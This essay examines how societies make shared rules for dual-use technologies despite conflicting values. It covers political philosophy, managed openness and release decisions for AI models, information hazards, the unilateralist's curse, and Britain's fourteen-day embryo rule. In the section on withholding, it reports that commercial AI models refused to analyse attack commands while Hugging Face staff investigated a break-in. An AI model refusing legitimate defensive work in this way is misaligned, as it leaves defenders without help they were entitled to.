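# Making rules for powerful technologies when societies disagree about values

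## What it takes to make rules when people disagree about values

People whose ideas of what is good contradict each other can support the same law. For example, one supporter of a law protecting endangered species may believe that humans have duties to other species, whether or not those species are useful. Another may believe that only human welfare matters, and want to save an obscure plant because it may one day yield a medicine. Each thinks the other's reason is wrong, but both vote for the law. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave a milder version of this example in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994) and remarked that such convergence is an everyday part of law.

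The same problem arises, on a larger scale, with technologies that can do great good and great damage. Since 1945 governments have tried to make common rules for nuclear energy, research on embryos and dangerous germs, encryption and, lately, artificial intelligence, even though citizens and states disagree about sovereignty, human dignity, freedom and security. Some of the rules lasted for decades, while others failed within a few years or never came into force. Political philosophers have developed several accounts of how people can share a rule without sharing the values behind it. Most concern a single democratic society, so they need some adjustment to apply to relations between states.

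### Values, facts and interests

Suppose a government plans to dam the only river where a certain fish lives. Biologists disagree about whether the fish would survive in the reservoir, which is a dispute about facts. Farmers downstream and the electricity company both want the water, which is a conflict of interests. Some citizens also believe it is wrong to wipe out a species for cheaper power, while others think it is acceptable. This is a value disagreement, a conflict over what is good, right or worth protecting that would remain even if all parties agreed on the facts.

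Each kind of disagreement calls for a different remedy. A dispute about facts calls for research, preferably by people both sides trust and after they have agreed on what will count as an answer. Parties to a conflict of interest can bargain. The company can release water in the dry months, for example, or pay the farmers. Neither remedy does much to resolve a conflict of values. Someone who thinks the extinction is wrong may see an offer of money as a bribe, and another survey of the fish won't address their objection. The parties can still look for a rule that both can live under while each continues to think the other is mistaken.

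A clash of interests is easy to confuse with a disagreement about values. Alexander Latham-Gambi (2020), in *Jeremy Waldron and the Circumstances of Politics*, illustrates the difference with two people who both intend to eat the last biscuit on a plate. They are in conflict, but they disagree only if each thinks that he ought to have it or has a right to it. They then share a concept, such as a right, and differ over how it applies, which gives them something to argue about.

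People can disagree about values in good faith. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2006) cites the political philosopher John Rawls's warning that it is unrealistic to trace all our differences to ignorance and perversity, or to rivalry for power, status and gain. Waldron adds that accepting this doesn't require relativism, because there may be a true answer about what rights people have even if conscientious people fail to agree on it.

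Real disputes mix all three, and the parties have reasons to mislabel them. A company may present its interest as a principle. A dispute that looks purely technical may also depend on values. For example, experts may argue over how much evidence a government should have before it forbids something that has a small chance of killing a great many people, and no experiment can settle how much is enough.

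### Overlapping consensus

The most demanding way to share a rule without sharing values is for everyone to believe in the rule for their own reasons. John Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, started from the premise that people who can think and worship freely will always disagree about the meaning and purpose of life, and that only an oppressive state could keep them all to one doctrine. He concluded that a democracy cannot base its institutions on Catholicism, Marxism, or even the liberal philosophies of Kant and Mill. He proposed a narrower "political conception of justice", which takes ideas already familiar in a society's public life, such as fair cooperation between free and equal citizens, and builds from them a set of principles for its basic institutions.

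An overlapping consensus exists when people with opposed doctrines accept the same principles as right, each for their own reasons. Rawls compared the principles to theorems that people can derive from different premises. In his model case, a religious believer accepts toleration and the basic liberties because she believes that faith must be free. A follower of Kant or Mill accepts them because they follow from the ideal of autonomy or individuality. A third person does not derive the principles from any wider doctrine, but judges that the political values they express normally outweigh any values that conflict with them.

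Such an agreement is stable because no party supports it only because that party is weak. Rawls's test is whether a group would still keep the principles if it grew to dominate the society. The believer in the model case would, since her own religion requires it. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century would not have, because both held that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and repress heresy. Where they tolerated each other, they did so only until one side could win.

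The main objection is that Rawls obtains consensus by leaving out the people who disagree most. He treated opposed doctrines as equally permissible if they respect the limits set by the principles of justice, and in later work he called doctrines that reject those limits "unreasonable". Latham-Gambi notes that people who hold such doctrines will be unable to accept the political conception. The exclusion may extend beyond fanatics, since Rawls himself doubted whether utilitarians could belong to a stable consensus. Utilitarians judge institutions by the total or average welfare they produce, and restricting the liberties of a few might sometimes raise the total.

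Rawls replied that he never claimed an overlapping consensus is always available, and that often it plainly is not until firmly held beliefs change. He added that a small intolerant minority does not unsettle a society in which the vast majority can trust that power will stay with people who believe in the principles. This is a fair answer for a country where the intolerant are few, but a weak one for relations between states, where the party outside the consensus may be a great power with an arsenal. Rawls designed the theory first for the institutions of one democracy and left relations between states for a later extension.

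### Modus vivendi

Parties who share no principle may still be able to agree on a modus vivendi, a truce that each keeps because the present balance of power and interests makes it worthwhile. Rawls's typical case is a treaty between two states with conflicting aims. Prudent negotiators look for an equilibrium, in which neither state would gain by violating the terms and everybody knows this. Each state then complies out of national interest, which includes its interest in a reputation for honouring treaties. Both remain ready to pursue their goals at the other's expense if conditions change. Rawls therefore objects that such a truce gives only the appearance of unity and lasts no longer than the circumstances that produced it.

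In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), the British philosopher John Gray defended the truce as an ideal worth pursuing, whereas Rawls had considered it second-best. James Bourke reconstructs Gray's argument in *The Politics of Incommensurability* (2011), a study of thinkers who hold that some values can't be measured on a common scale. Conflicting ways of life often have to share a territory, and nearly all of them have an interest in peace because hardly anything people value can flourish in a civil war. The terms of a truce will vary with the place and the parties, and only some will be liberal. Gray objected to liberal philosophers who rank a self-directed way of life above all others and expect the whole world to converge on it. A truce can include people Rawls would call unreasonable, as long as they prefer peace to war.

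On Bourke's reading, Gray also thought it right to revise a settlement when it no longer gives one of the parties a livable peace, but not when one of them has grown strong enough to extract better terms. This only partly answers Rawls, who was worried about when the parties would in fact reopen a truce, rather than when they should.

Rawls gave a better answer to the charge of fragility, which is that a truce can grow into a consensus. After the Reformation, people accepted toleration reluctantly, as the only alternative to endless civil strife. Rawls conjectured how, over generations, their descendants might have come to believe in it. In his account, most people's beliefs are loosely organised, and few people work out whether their religion strictly implies or forbids a given political arrangement. They can therefore first come to appreciate what the arrangement does for them, above all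 that it takes their basic liberties off the political agenda. Trust grows over the years as they see the other side keep its part, and Rawls observed that it is hard to believe in the damnation of people with whom one has long cooperated on fair terms. If they later notice a conflict between the arrangement and their doctrine, they may well revise the doctrine.

Bourke also objects that a politics that puts peace first can shelter oppression. Enslaved people in America had their own culture, and if someone showed that this culture depended on slavery, Gray's standard might count slavery as part of a legitimate settlement. Bourke concedes that Gray would answer that slavery violates a minimum standard of decency that every society must meet. But many less blatant injustices don't violate that minimum, and people are sometimes right to break the peace to end them. This matters for treaties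 too, because the terms of a truce reflect how strong each party was when they made it, and a weaker party may comply for years without ever thinking the terms just.

### Incompletely theorized agreement

The supporters of the species law all want it, so their agreement is more than a truce, but they share no principle that explains it. Sunstein called this an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on a particular rule or outcome and leave the deeper reasons for it unsettled. He noticed that people can often agree on a case while disagreeing about abstractions, and he advised moving to a more specific question whenever the argument gets stuck. This reverses the approach of Rawls, who hoped that people who disagreed about particulars could agree on something more abstract. People can accept a speed limit of 60 miles an hour, and agree that a driver broke it, without sharing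 a theory of criminal punishment. The fourteen-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory is a well-known rule of this kind.

Sunstein also applied the term to a seemingly opposite case, in which people agree on a general phrase but leave its application open. Legislators who could never have settled the details have created regulatory agencies by agreeing that rules should be "feasible" or "reasonable", or should provide "a margin of safety". Officials who had no part in the bargain then have to decide what the phrase means. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, Sunstein (2007) argues that constitution-making depends on abstract formulas such as freedom of speech, while life under an existing constitution depends on agreement about particular doctrines and practices. In a treaty, a broad phrase mostly postpones the dispute until somebody has to apply it,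 whereas a precise limit settles something when the treaty is signed.

Agreements on particulars last because no party has to give up its deepest commitments or attack anyone else's, which Sunstein regards as a form of mutual respect. Judges with crowded dockets can also reach them quickly. Their weakness is that a rule without an agreed reason offers little guidance once circumstances change. If chemists learned to synthesise any useful compound without studying plants, the supporter who wanted medicines would lose her reason for the species law, while the one who believed in duties to nature would keep his. The law might then lose its majority even though nobody's values had changed.

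Sunstein admits that his method has disadvantages, and says that people should turn to more abstract theory when they cannot decide a case otherwise. This works tolerably well in courts, which hear similar cases repeatedly and can correct an early mistake in a later judgment, but it is less reassuring where there may be only one case.

### Agreement on a fair procedure

Sometimes people cannot agree even on a particular rule but still need one. Waldron calls this predicament the "circumstances of politics". Latham-Gambi quotes his definition from *Law and Disagreement* (1999): people feel a need for "a common framework or decision or course of action" but disagree about what it should be. Waldron's solution is to agree on how to decide. He argues that it would not work to let a legislature's decision stand unless it violates rights, because the citizens disagree about whether it does. As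 Hobbes saw, a procedure has to settle the controversy without reigniting it, so people on both sides must be able to accept the reasons for choosing it. This excludes any procedure chosen because it favours one answer.

Waldron distinguishes two sorts of acceptable reasons. Outcome-related reasons favour a procedure that is likely to find the right answer. Process-related reasons concern who is entitled to take part, whatever the result. He gives great weight to process-related reasons, and they lead him to voting. In passages quoted in Christopher Eisgruber's *Democracy and Disagreement* (2002), Waldron explains that a majority decision gives each person's view equal weight and so respects the people who hold those views. This respect is supposed to keep the losers loyal. A citizen who voted against a measure can think both that it should not have passed and that it should now take effect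 because the majority chose it. Some philosophers have called this a paradox of democracy. Waldron replies that every political theory faces it if the theory covers both what is right and how to decide.

The philosopher Thomas Christiano objected that people disagree about procedures as much as they do about outcomes. If every disagreement calls for a procedure, then choosing that procedure calls for another, and so on without end, so people might as well take a stand on the original question. Waldron answers that a society has to design some procedure anyway, and that considerations of fairness, voice and participation arise only because people disagree. Further disagreement about those considerations is no reason to ignore them. He adds that Christiano has not shown that the regress is vicious. The reply is sound as far as it goes, but it does not make people agree.

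Latham-Gambi thinks people's sense that they need to act together is more fundamental than their disagreement, and that procedures work when citizens can see the result as something their community did. Drawing lots would be fair, but nobody would regard the outcome as a collective decision. Rival states lack this sense of belonging to one political body. They also have no world legislature whose majority can bind the minority, and under international law a treaty generally binds only the states that consent to it. A procedure between states is therefore often a negotiation in which any of them may refuse.

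### What powerful technologies add

Many disagreements don't need a common answer. Waldron's examples are transubstantiation (the Catholic doctrine that bread and wine become the body and blood of Christ), the meaning of *Hamlet* and the worth of a purely contemplative life. Neighbours can disagree about these indefinitely and leave one another alone. Powerful technologies reduce the range of disagreements that can be left unsettled. Two countries with different ideas of acceptable risk can each regulate their own restaurants, but if one of them allows careless work on a contagious virus, the other may suffer the epidemic.

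The four forms of agreement also rely, to varying degrees, on the chance to revisit decisions. Voters who lose an election can hope to win the next, and a court can overrule itself. But nobody can undo the release of a germ that has spread around the world, or recall a design that thousands of people have copied. There is also little time to reach agreement. Rawls describes a truce that turns into conviction over generations, while a technique can spread from a few laboratories into wide use within several years. The technique may even upset the balance of power on which the truce over it depends.

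Some technologies also let one state, one company or conceivably one laboratory expose the whole world to a danger that most people would refuse. In ordinary politics, a dissenting minority can complain, obstruct and campaign, but it cannot impose its own policy on everyone else. Rawls could leave intolerant sects outside his consensus because they were few. A rule for a sufficiently dangerous technology may fail even if it binds nearly everyone, because the number of holdouts matters much less than their capability.

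How well rule-makers can cope with disagreement about values depends partly on physical features of the technology. Most of the hard cases are dual-use, which means that the same knowledge or equipment serves both beneficial and harmful ends. A tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. A complete ban would therefore give up benefits that people want, and a partial ban requires somebody to distinguish permitted work from forbidden work. Some technologies need an excludable input, which is one that its holders can withhold from others. Enriched uranium, the fuel of certain reactors and bombs, is the classic example because making it takes large and expensive plants. A published recipe is not excludable, since nobody can take it back from those who have read it. Holders of an excludable input can constrain even a party that never accepted the rule. This control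 partly substitutes for agreement, though the constrained party may resent it.

Verification means checking that the parties are keeping a rule, using methods they have agreed on. Inspectors may count equipment, take samples or compare records. Rawls said that agreement on his principles of justice is worthless unless people also agree on how to weigh evidence and judge whether institutions satisfy them. Rival states need such agreement even more. A truce holds because each side knows that the other gains nothing by cheating, but a state that could cheat undetected might gain a lot. However, an inspector who can confirm that a laboratory makes no weapons may also learn its commercial or military secrets.

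Anyone who looks to an earlier rule for guidance has to establish three things. The first is what its parties disagreed about, because a treaty that settled a conflict of interests is poor evidence about conflicts of values. The second is whether they agreed on a principle, a rule without a shared reason for it, a truce, or a way of making decisions. The third, and hardest, is why the rule held or failed. Nearly any rule holds while nobody has both the means and a motive to break it. The best evidence of whether a party complied out of conviction, for advantage, or because it had no choice is how it acts once it becomes strong enough to break the rule, loses its original reason for supporting it, or has a decision go against it.

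## Managed openness: sharing a technology on conditions

Anyone who wants the benefits of a dual-use technology but fears its misuse can try to share it on conditions. A government may sell reactor fuel to another country as long as inspectors can see where it goes, and a laboratory may send virus samples only to researchers with a secure building. "Managed openness" is a loose label for sharing a technology's knowledge, materials or benefits on conditions about who gets what, when and under what supervision. These conditions give people with conflicting values more to bargain over. A party that rejects a ban and one that rejects free release might both accept release to certain users, after a delay, with records of what those users do.

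In *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) analysed 98 academic concepts containing the word "open" or "openness", from open surgery to open-source software, and found no clear consensus on what openness means in AI.

### What can be shared, and on what terms

The holder of a technology can grant one kind of openness without granting the others. A vaccine maker can publish the idea behind its vaccine, send out samples of the virus, sell the production equipment, export finished doses, or let outsiders inspect the factory. A country can use the doses without having the virus. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same point about AI in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). A laboratory can be open about its goals, plans and safety methods while keeping its source code secret.

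Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, divide a release decision into content, timing and distribution. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, add the style of access, since a user who may only put questions to an AI model can do less with it than one who may modify it. The main levers follow from these choices:

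- Staged timing gives some people the technology before others. People who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker first and the public later, once a repair is ready.
- Vetting limits access to users who meet a standard, such as a licence or a secure laboratory.
- Supervised use leaves the technology with its holder, who can keep records and cut a user off.
- Redaction releases a result without the details that someone would need to reproduce it.
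- An exchange offers benefits in return for inspection, as the United States did with civilian nuclear help under its Atoms for Peace programme of the 1950s. Such an exchange works only while the holder has something excludable to offer.

The Quincy Institute, an American foreign-policy think tank, proposed combining several controls on research with China in *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness In US Research Collaboration* (2026). The proposal would sort fields by the nature, likelihood and consequences of the risk. A field is green, and fully open, if all three are low. It is yellow if at least one is elevated, and red if two are high or the consequences alone would be catastrophic. Scientists would register yellow projects with an approved body, while red work would stay classified or inside the United States. The middle tier is a problem because the proposal aims to revive cooperation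 with China, but its outline of the tiers reserves yellow work for allies. The proposal also takes the red tier largely from existing government lists, one of which names artificial intelligence and biotechnology as whole fields.

### Arguments for opening and for withholding

The economic case for openness is that one person's use of an idea or a program does not leave less for others, so publishing it spreads the benefits at almost no cost. The effect on later progress is less clear, because a firm that cannot profit from its discoveries may invest less in making them. Bostrom thought that a laboratory that chose to publish more would probably speed up AI research, but that a general rule requiring publication might speed it up or slow it down.

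Openness also invites scrutiny from outsiders, who may correct developers' optimism about safety. Developers soon learn whether their system works, but they get much less feedback on whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about that. A third argument for openness is that one company or small group will find it harder to monopolise the benefits if everybody has the same algorithms. Bostrom added that computing power would then matter more, which favours those who are already rich.

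Bostrom's main argument for restriction was about competition. Suppose the safety work on an advanced AI system takes six months after everything else is finished. A developer with a two-year lead can wait and stay ahead, but one whose rivals have the same code and are a month behind will lose the lead by waiting. The more rivals there are, the more likely one of them is to skip the safety work. Misuse is another reason to withhold a technology. Bostrom expected that if engineering a destructive organism became cheap while protection stayed very expensive, somebody would eventually release one, and that the danger would grow with the number of people able to do so.

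Irreversibility seems to favour restriction too, but Kembery and colleagues warn that excessive restriction can centralise power and stifle research, and that these effects may also be hard to undo.

Bostrom's conclusions depended on what a laboratory was open about. He favoured sharing safety methods, as long as this didn't reveal too much else, and generally welcomed openness about goals and governance. Openness about code does little harm in the early years, when the information would spread anyway, but more near the end of a race. However, a laboratory that reserves the right to stop sharing later cannot credibly promise to share the final benefits, and that promise was one of the main reasons for being open. Bostrom presented these conclusions as preliminary, and they rest on reasoning about incentives rather than measurements.

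### When knowledge is the danger

An information hazard is a risk from spreading true information. Such information is hard to guard because, unlike flasks of a virus, the people who remember a recipe can't be counted. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue that biological information increasingly worries security experts more than biological materials do, and that existing controls handle it badly. One of their cases is the dispute over research that made H5N1 bird flu easier to transmit. They advise scientists to look for hazards before doing an experiment, to consider how much the result would help good and bad actors, and to disclose it in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones.

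Warning others about a security gap can itself create a hazard. Companies that synthesize DNA for customers screen orders for dangerous sequences, and a researcher who finds a gap in the screening may want to prove it exists. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* (2024) advises against demonstrating such a gap with actual biology, and recommends taking as few steps as possible towards a real hazard.

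Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, tried to separate the factors that determine whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. Attackers gain little from a paper if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway or cannot apply it. Those who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. The same reasoning applies to defenders, but they also need a fix. Publication helps them more if it gets many people working on the problem, an effective fix exists, and the fix can reach everyone who needs it.

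Software flaws do well by these criteria because programmers can often write a repair within weeks, and computers install it automatically. Locks do worse. In 2003 a researcher described how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Some viruses still have no vaccine, despite efforts to make one. Nuclear weapons do worst, since knowing how to design a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build better protection against a bomb.

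Shevlane and Dafoe argued that much AI research is more like research on locks than on software, because AI can exploit social habits that are hard to change. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the phone, and engineers cannot patch people's habit of recognising one another by voice. Software that detects synthetic speech might help, but somebody would have to monitor calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade the detector. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases. Their argument is weaker for AI that finds flaws in software, because those flaws can be patched, although patches only protect people who install them. They also did not consider the benefits of publication beyond security.

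Shevlane and Dafoe recommend that researchers considering a risky publication ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. They reject the excuse, which researchers often give, that someone else would soon publish the same result. If every group relies on that excuse, the least cautious group decides for all of them.

### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) showed that this can happen even when everyone means well. Suppose several laboratories have discovered how to make a virus more dangerous. Publishing the method would do more harm than good, but each laboratory has to judge this for itself and may get it wrong. Since the method becomes public if even one laboratory publishes it, the outcome depends on the most optimistic judgement rather than the average one.

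Let p be the probability that a given actor wrongly judges release to be safe. That actor holds back with probability 1 − p. If n actors judge independently, they all hold back with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one of them releases is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If ten actors each independently have a 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With twenty actors it is about 88%. Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that the winner may have paid too much, since every other bidder valued the item at less.

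The result depends heavily on the assumption that the actors judge independently. If all ten rely on the same adviser and always reach the same verdict, the probability of release is only 10%. If they all follow one adviser half the time and judge independently otherwise, it is about 38%. Real laboratories read the same papers and hire from the same universities, so the simple formula probably overstates the effect of adding another laboratory. But shared information can also mislead every laboratory at once, in which case the error rate is higher than it seemed.

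Actors also differ in caution. If nine actors each have an error rate of 1% and the tenth has one of 60%, the probability of release is about 63%, nearly the same as for ten actors who each have an error rate of 10%. Making the nine more careful would hardly lower that probability.

Bostrom and colleagues discuss three remedies. The first is for the actors to pool their evidence and deliberate, but they may not know of one another, and sharing the evidence may spread the information they are worried about. The second is for each actor to correct for the curse alone, by asking what the release is worth on the assumption that everyone else has decided against it. In one version of their model, a lone actor would release anything with an estimated value above zero, but each of four actors should require an estimated value of at least 1, which is one standard deviation of the error in their estimates.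 The actors can do this without communicating, but they need to know how many others there are and how error-prone they are.

The third remedy is to defer to a group or an institution even when one disagrees with it, much as Waldron's citizen accepts a vote that she lost. Its slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought". Deference works only as well as the institution does. Requiring everyone's consent reverses the problem. If ten states each have a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a beneficial treaty, and each has a veto, they will block it about 65% of the time. Deference can also suppress dissenters who are right. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour their principle of conformity.

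The model is also limited where values conflict, because it assumes that all the actors want the common good and that a release has one true value, which some of them misjudge. In the late 1970s the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it. They knew that this might help other countries build one, but thought it more important to end the secrecy that kept nuclear policy from public scrutiny. Better evidence about proliferation might not have changed their minds. When actors differ in values like this, the formula still gives the chance that somebody publishes, but it can't be used to show that publishing is a mistake, and pooling evidence will not bring them to agree.

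### Whom withholding delays

Restricting a technology is often a way to delay its use, so the value of a restriction depends on whom it delays. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) analyses this mathematically for open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. It distinguishes three groups: sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals; opportunists, who would misuse a model only if it were easy to get; and defenders, such as the many people who maintain and repair software.

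The developer has four options. It can keep the model behind a controlled service, or give selected defenders a head start before releasing the weights. It can also release the weights at once, either with built-in safeguards or with hardly any. Commey scores each option by its total welfare:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I.

Here b(t) is the flow of benefits at time t, and H(t) is the flow of harm, which grows with opportunistic misuse and with the adversaries' advantage over defenders. The discount rate ρ makes later benefits and harms count for less. I is a one-time deduction for irreversible losses.

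When a model is restricted, adversaries and defenders both look for a substitute, which they might steal, build, or get from a foreign developer. Commey assumes that this takes adversaries 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43, so about 61% of adversaries and 50% of defenders would have a substitute after one year. If the model is equally useful to both groups, releasing it then adds more to defenders' expected capability, because more of them still lack a substitute. Release adds more to adversaries' expected capability if defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries do, or if the model is much more useful for attack. Opportunists, who have few other sources, gain nearly the full capability from a release.

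Withholding a technology does the clearest net harm when an adversary already has an adequate substitute, because it deprives defenders without making the adversary less capable. Even then, the protection and other benefits of release must outweigh the added opportunistic misuse and the irreversible losses. Defenders faced a similar problem in July 2026, when Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, investigated a break-in to its systems. Commercial models refused to analyse the attack commands, so the company's staff completed the work with an open-weight model on their own machines. Commey cautions that this was not a controlled comparison.

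A head start does little to help defenders if they are slow to use it. If they need two years on average to deploy protection while adversaries need three months to find a substitute, a one-year head start has only an 11% chance of working. Built-in safeguards can help by deterring casual misuse, even though experts can remove them.

With Commey's illustrative starting values, giving defenders a head start of 1.72 years did slightly better than immediate release with safeguards, and both did clearly better than permanent control. He then tested 2,048 combinations of values for thirteen inputs. Safeguarded release came out best in 43.6% of them, a defender head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and nearly unrestricted release in 6.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs, so they do not show how often each policy would be right in practice. Controlled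 access, for example, came out best in 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones.

Nobody has measured how quickly adversaries or defenders obtain substitutes. The model also treats their searches as independent, which excludes a leak that reaches everyone on the same day. It supports only the conditional conclusion that a developer who claims to gain time by withholding a technology has to show that doing so delays attackers more than defenders, or that it prevents enough casual misuse to justify withholding it.

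### The same estimates, different verdicts

Some of the inputs are value judgements. Commey uses a discount rate of 0.35 a year in every run, so a harm ten years away counts for about 3% of the same harm today, unless the one-time charge covers it. Someone who thinks future people matter as much as present ones would reject this rate even if they agreed with him on the facts about AI.

Bostrom found the same division. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so someone who prioritizes people now alive has a strong reason to speed up a technology that might extend their lives. Someone who gives future generations equal weight will care more about avoiding a catastrophe that would prevent those generations from existing.

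People also divide in similar ways over liberty and equality. Suppose everyone agrees that releasing a certain AI model would save 1,000 lives in poor countries and carry a 1% chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected number of lives saved equals the expected number lost. Someone who thinks deaths in a single catastrophe are worse than the same number of scattered deaths will oppose release. Someone who thinks it unjust for rich countries to keep such a tool to themselves will support it. A third person may hold that adults should be free to use software unless the state can show they are likely to harm others, and reject comparing expected deaths as the right test.

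Whittlestone and Ovadya suspect that most disagreements about openness in AI come from differing beliefs about how large the risks are, whether restriction works, and how soon more dangerous systems will arrive. If they are right, research could narrow many of the disputes. But they accept that some people value openness so highly that they would oppose any restriction on principle.

Governments often cover these differences with the formula "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". Biggs (2026), in *Moving Past a Binary Framework*, traces it to a 2016 European Union pilot scheme for research data, where it meant that scientists should share their data unless they had a reason, such as privacy, to withhold some of it. Officials later applied it to international research as a whole. Biggs objects that this use implies every gain in security reduces openness. Scientists take it as a demand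 to give up foreign partners, while security officials, whose job is to reduce risk, conclude that more closure is always safer. He would keep the formula for data but describe openness and security in collaboration as "complementary and mutually reinforcing", a phrase he takes from the G7 group of rich democracies.

He has a point about collaboration, because partners who know each other's rules and connections can often share more. But his evidence that the wording itself does damage is weak, and he admits that the effects are hard to quantify. Publishing a dangerous recipe does involve a trade-off, as he accepts for data, because the author must either include a given detail or withhold it. Both phrases resemble the statutory words "feasible" and "reasonable" in Sunstein's account of incompletely theorized agreement. Governments with different values can agree to them because they leave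 open how much risk makes closure necessary, and officials must still decide that for each paper or virus sample.

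## Embryo research, cloning and genome editing

Better science could settle very little of the dispute over human embryos. By the early 1980s embryologists largely agreed on what happens in the first weeks after fertilisation, but people who fully accepted their account still disagreed about whether a scientist may grow an embryo, study it and let it die. The dispute also involved interests, since infertile couples wanted treatment and researchers wanted to work, but no bargain between these groups would have satisfied someone who thought the work was killing.

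Britain nevertheless adopted a precise rule that has lasted for more than thirty years. Governments at the United Nations later failed to agree on a treaty against cloning babies, although hardly any of them wanted to allow such cloning.

### Fourteen days

The first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, was born in England in July 1978. IVF also produced living human embryos that nobody would transfer to a womb. In July 1982 the British government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend rules. The sixteen members included doctors, lawyers, social workers, a professor of theology and the embryologist Anne McLaren. They took evidence from churches, medical colleges and campaigners, and received 695 letters and submissions from the public. Their conclusions appeared in the Department of Health & Social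 Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984).

Opponents of research argued that an embryo has the same moral status as a child because of its potential for human life. Since nobody may perform an experiment on a child that could kill it, they argued, nobody may do so on an embryo, which also cannot consent. They accepted that a ban would hold back work on infertility and inherited disease, but thought the principle mattered more. Some witnesses who supported research regarded the embryo as a collection of cells with no claim to protection. Most supporters thought an embryo deserved more respect than a laboratory animal, but were willing to weigh that respect against medical benefits.

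The committee declined to say when a person begins to exist and asked instead how it is right to treat an embryo. It wrote that any answer to the first question combines factual and moral judgements, although the question looks like one of fact. It agreed that embryos should have a special status and some protection in law, though less than a living child is due. Members could accept this while disagreeing about what an embryo is. An opponent might reply that nobody can know how to treat an embryo without first deciding what it is, and that changing the question decides the argument against anyone who believes an embryo is a child.

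A rule allowing some embryo research had to specify when the research must stop. The committee found no such point in biology, since development is continuous and each stage is as necessary as the next. It still wanted a precise limit to allay public anxiety, and witnesses had suggested several.

| Proposed limit | Days after fertilisation | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Embryo begins to implant in the womb | about 6 | Some groups that gave evidence |
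| Implantation is complete | about 11 to 13 | Medical Research Council, Royal College of Physicians |
| Fixed number of days | 14 | British Medical Association |
| Early neural development begins | 17 | Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists |
| Neural tube begins to close | 22 to 23, less a few days for safety | Some who thought only the capacity for pain mattered |

The committee chose a fourteen-day limit because of the primitive streak, a heap of cells that appears at one end of the embryo on about the fifteenth day. Occasionally two streaks form, and this is the last stage at which identical twins can arise. Until then the embryo could become one individual or two, so anyone who thinks a person must be an individual has a reason to draw the line there. The limit was also close enough to the end of implantation to satisfy those who preferred that stage. The committee proposed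 making it a crime to keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for longer, not counting time spent frozen.

Warnock later explained why she wanted a number. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes her as saying that the committee had not chosen fourteen arbitrarily, but that "everyone can count up to 14" and anyone can keep and examine records. A limit based on pain would have been closer to what many people cared about, but no inspector could have enforced it because nobody knew when an embryo's nervous system starts to work. With a count of days, a scientist and an inspector who disagree about an embryo's moral status can still agree on whether it has reached the limit.

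### The dissents and the law

Three members of the committee, including the neurologist John Marshall, opposed all experiments on embryos. They agreed that science cannot determine when a person begins, but thought it wrong to create something with the potential to become a person and then deliberately destroy it. They pointed out that surgeons had improved heart transplants by trying to save every patient, and saw no reason why IVF could not improve in the same way. They also predicted that the limits on research would loosen, with doctors eventually producing extra embryos on purpose and calling them "spare". Some scientists were already asking to experiment on embryos beyond fourteen days.

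Four other members accepted research on embryos left over from treatment, but not the creation of embryos for research. They thought that anyone who gave the embryo a special status could not justify creating one that had no chance of implantation. Their colleagues replied that a spare embryo has no such chance either, and that scientists cannot study fertilisation without sometimes creating an embryo. At most nine of the sixteen members therefore supported the recommendation to allow research on embryos of any origin. Even the three who opposed all experiments wanted a statutory licensing body to control the handling of embryos.

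The House of Lords first debated the report in October 1984. Lord Glenarthur, who opened for the government, spoke of the wonder and disquiet that IVF had caused, as Hansard (1984) records. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 to advance a bill that would have stopped embryo research, and the bill failed only because its opponents used up the time. Medical bodies then set up a voluntary licensing authority, and scientists campaigned on what their work could do against inherited disease. In April 1990 the Commons voted by 364 to 193 to allow research. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act allows research on an embryo only until fourteen days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever comes first, according to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), the regulator that the Act created. The Act and the regulator's powers came into force in 1991,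 according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publishes collection of views*.

The limit is an incompletely theorized agreement among people who would permit some research. Those who reject all research never agreed to it. They lost a vote in a Parliament whose right to decide they accepted, much like the outvoted citizen in Waldron's account of democracy.

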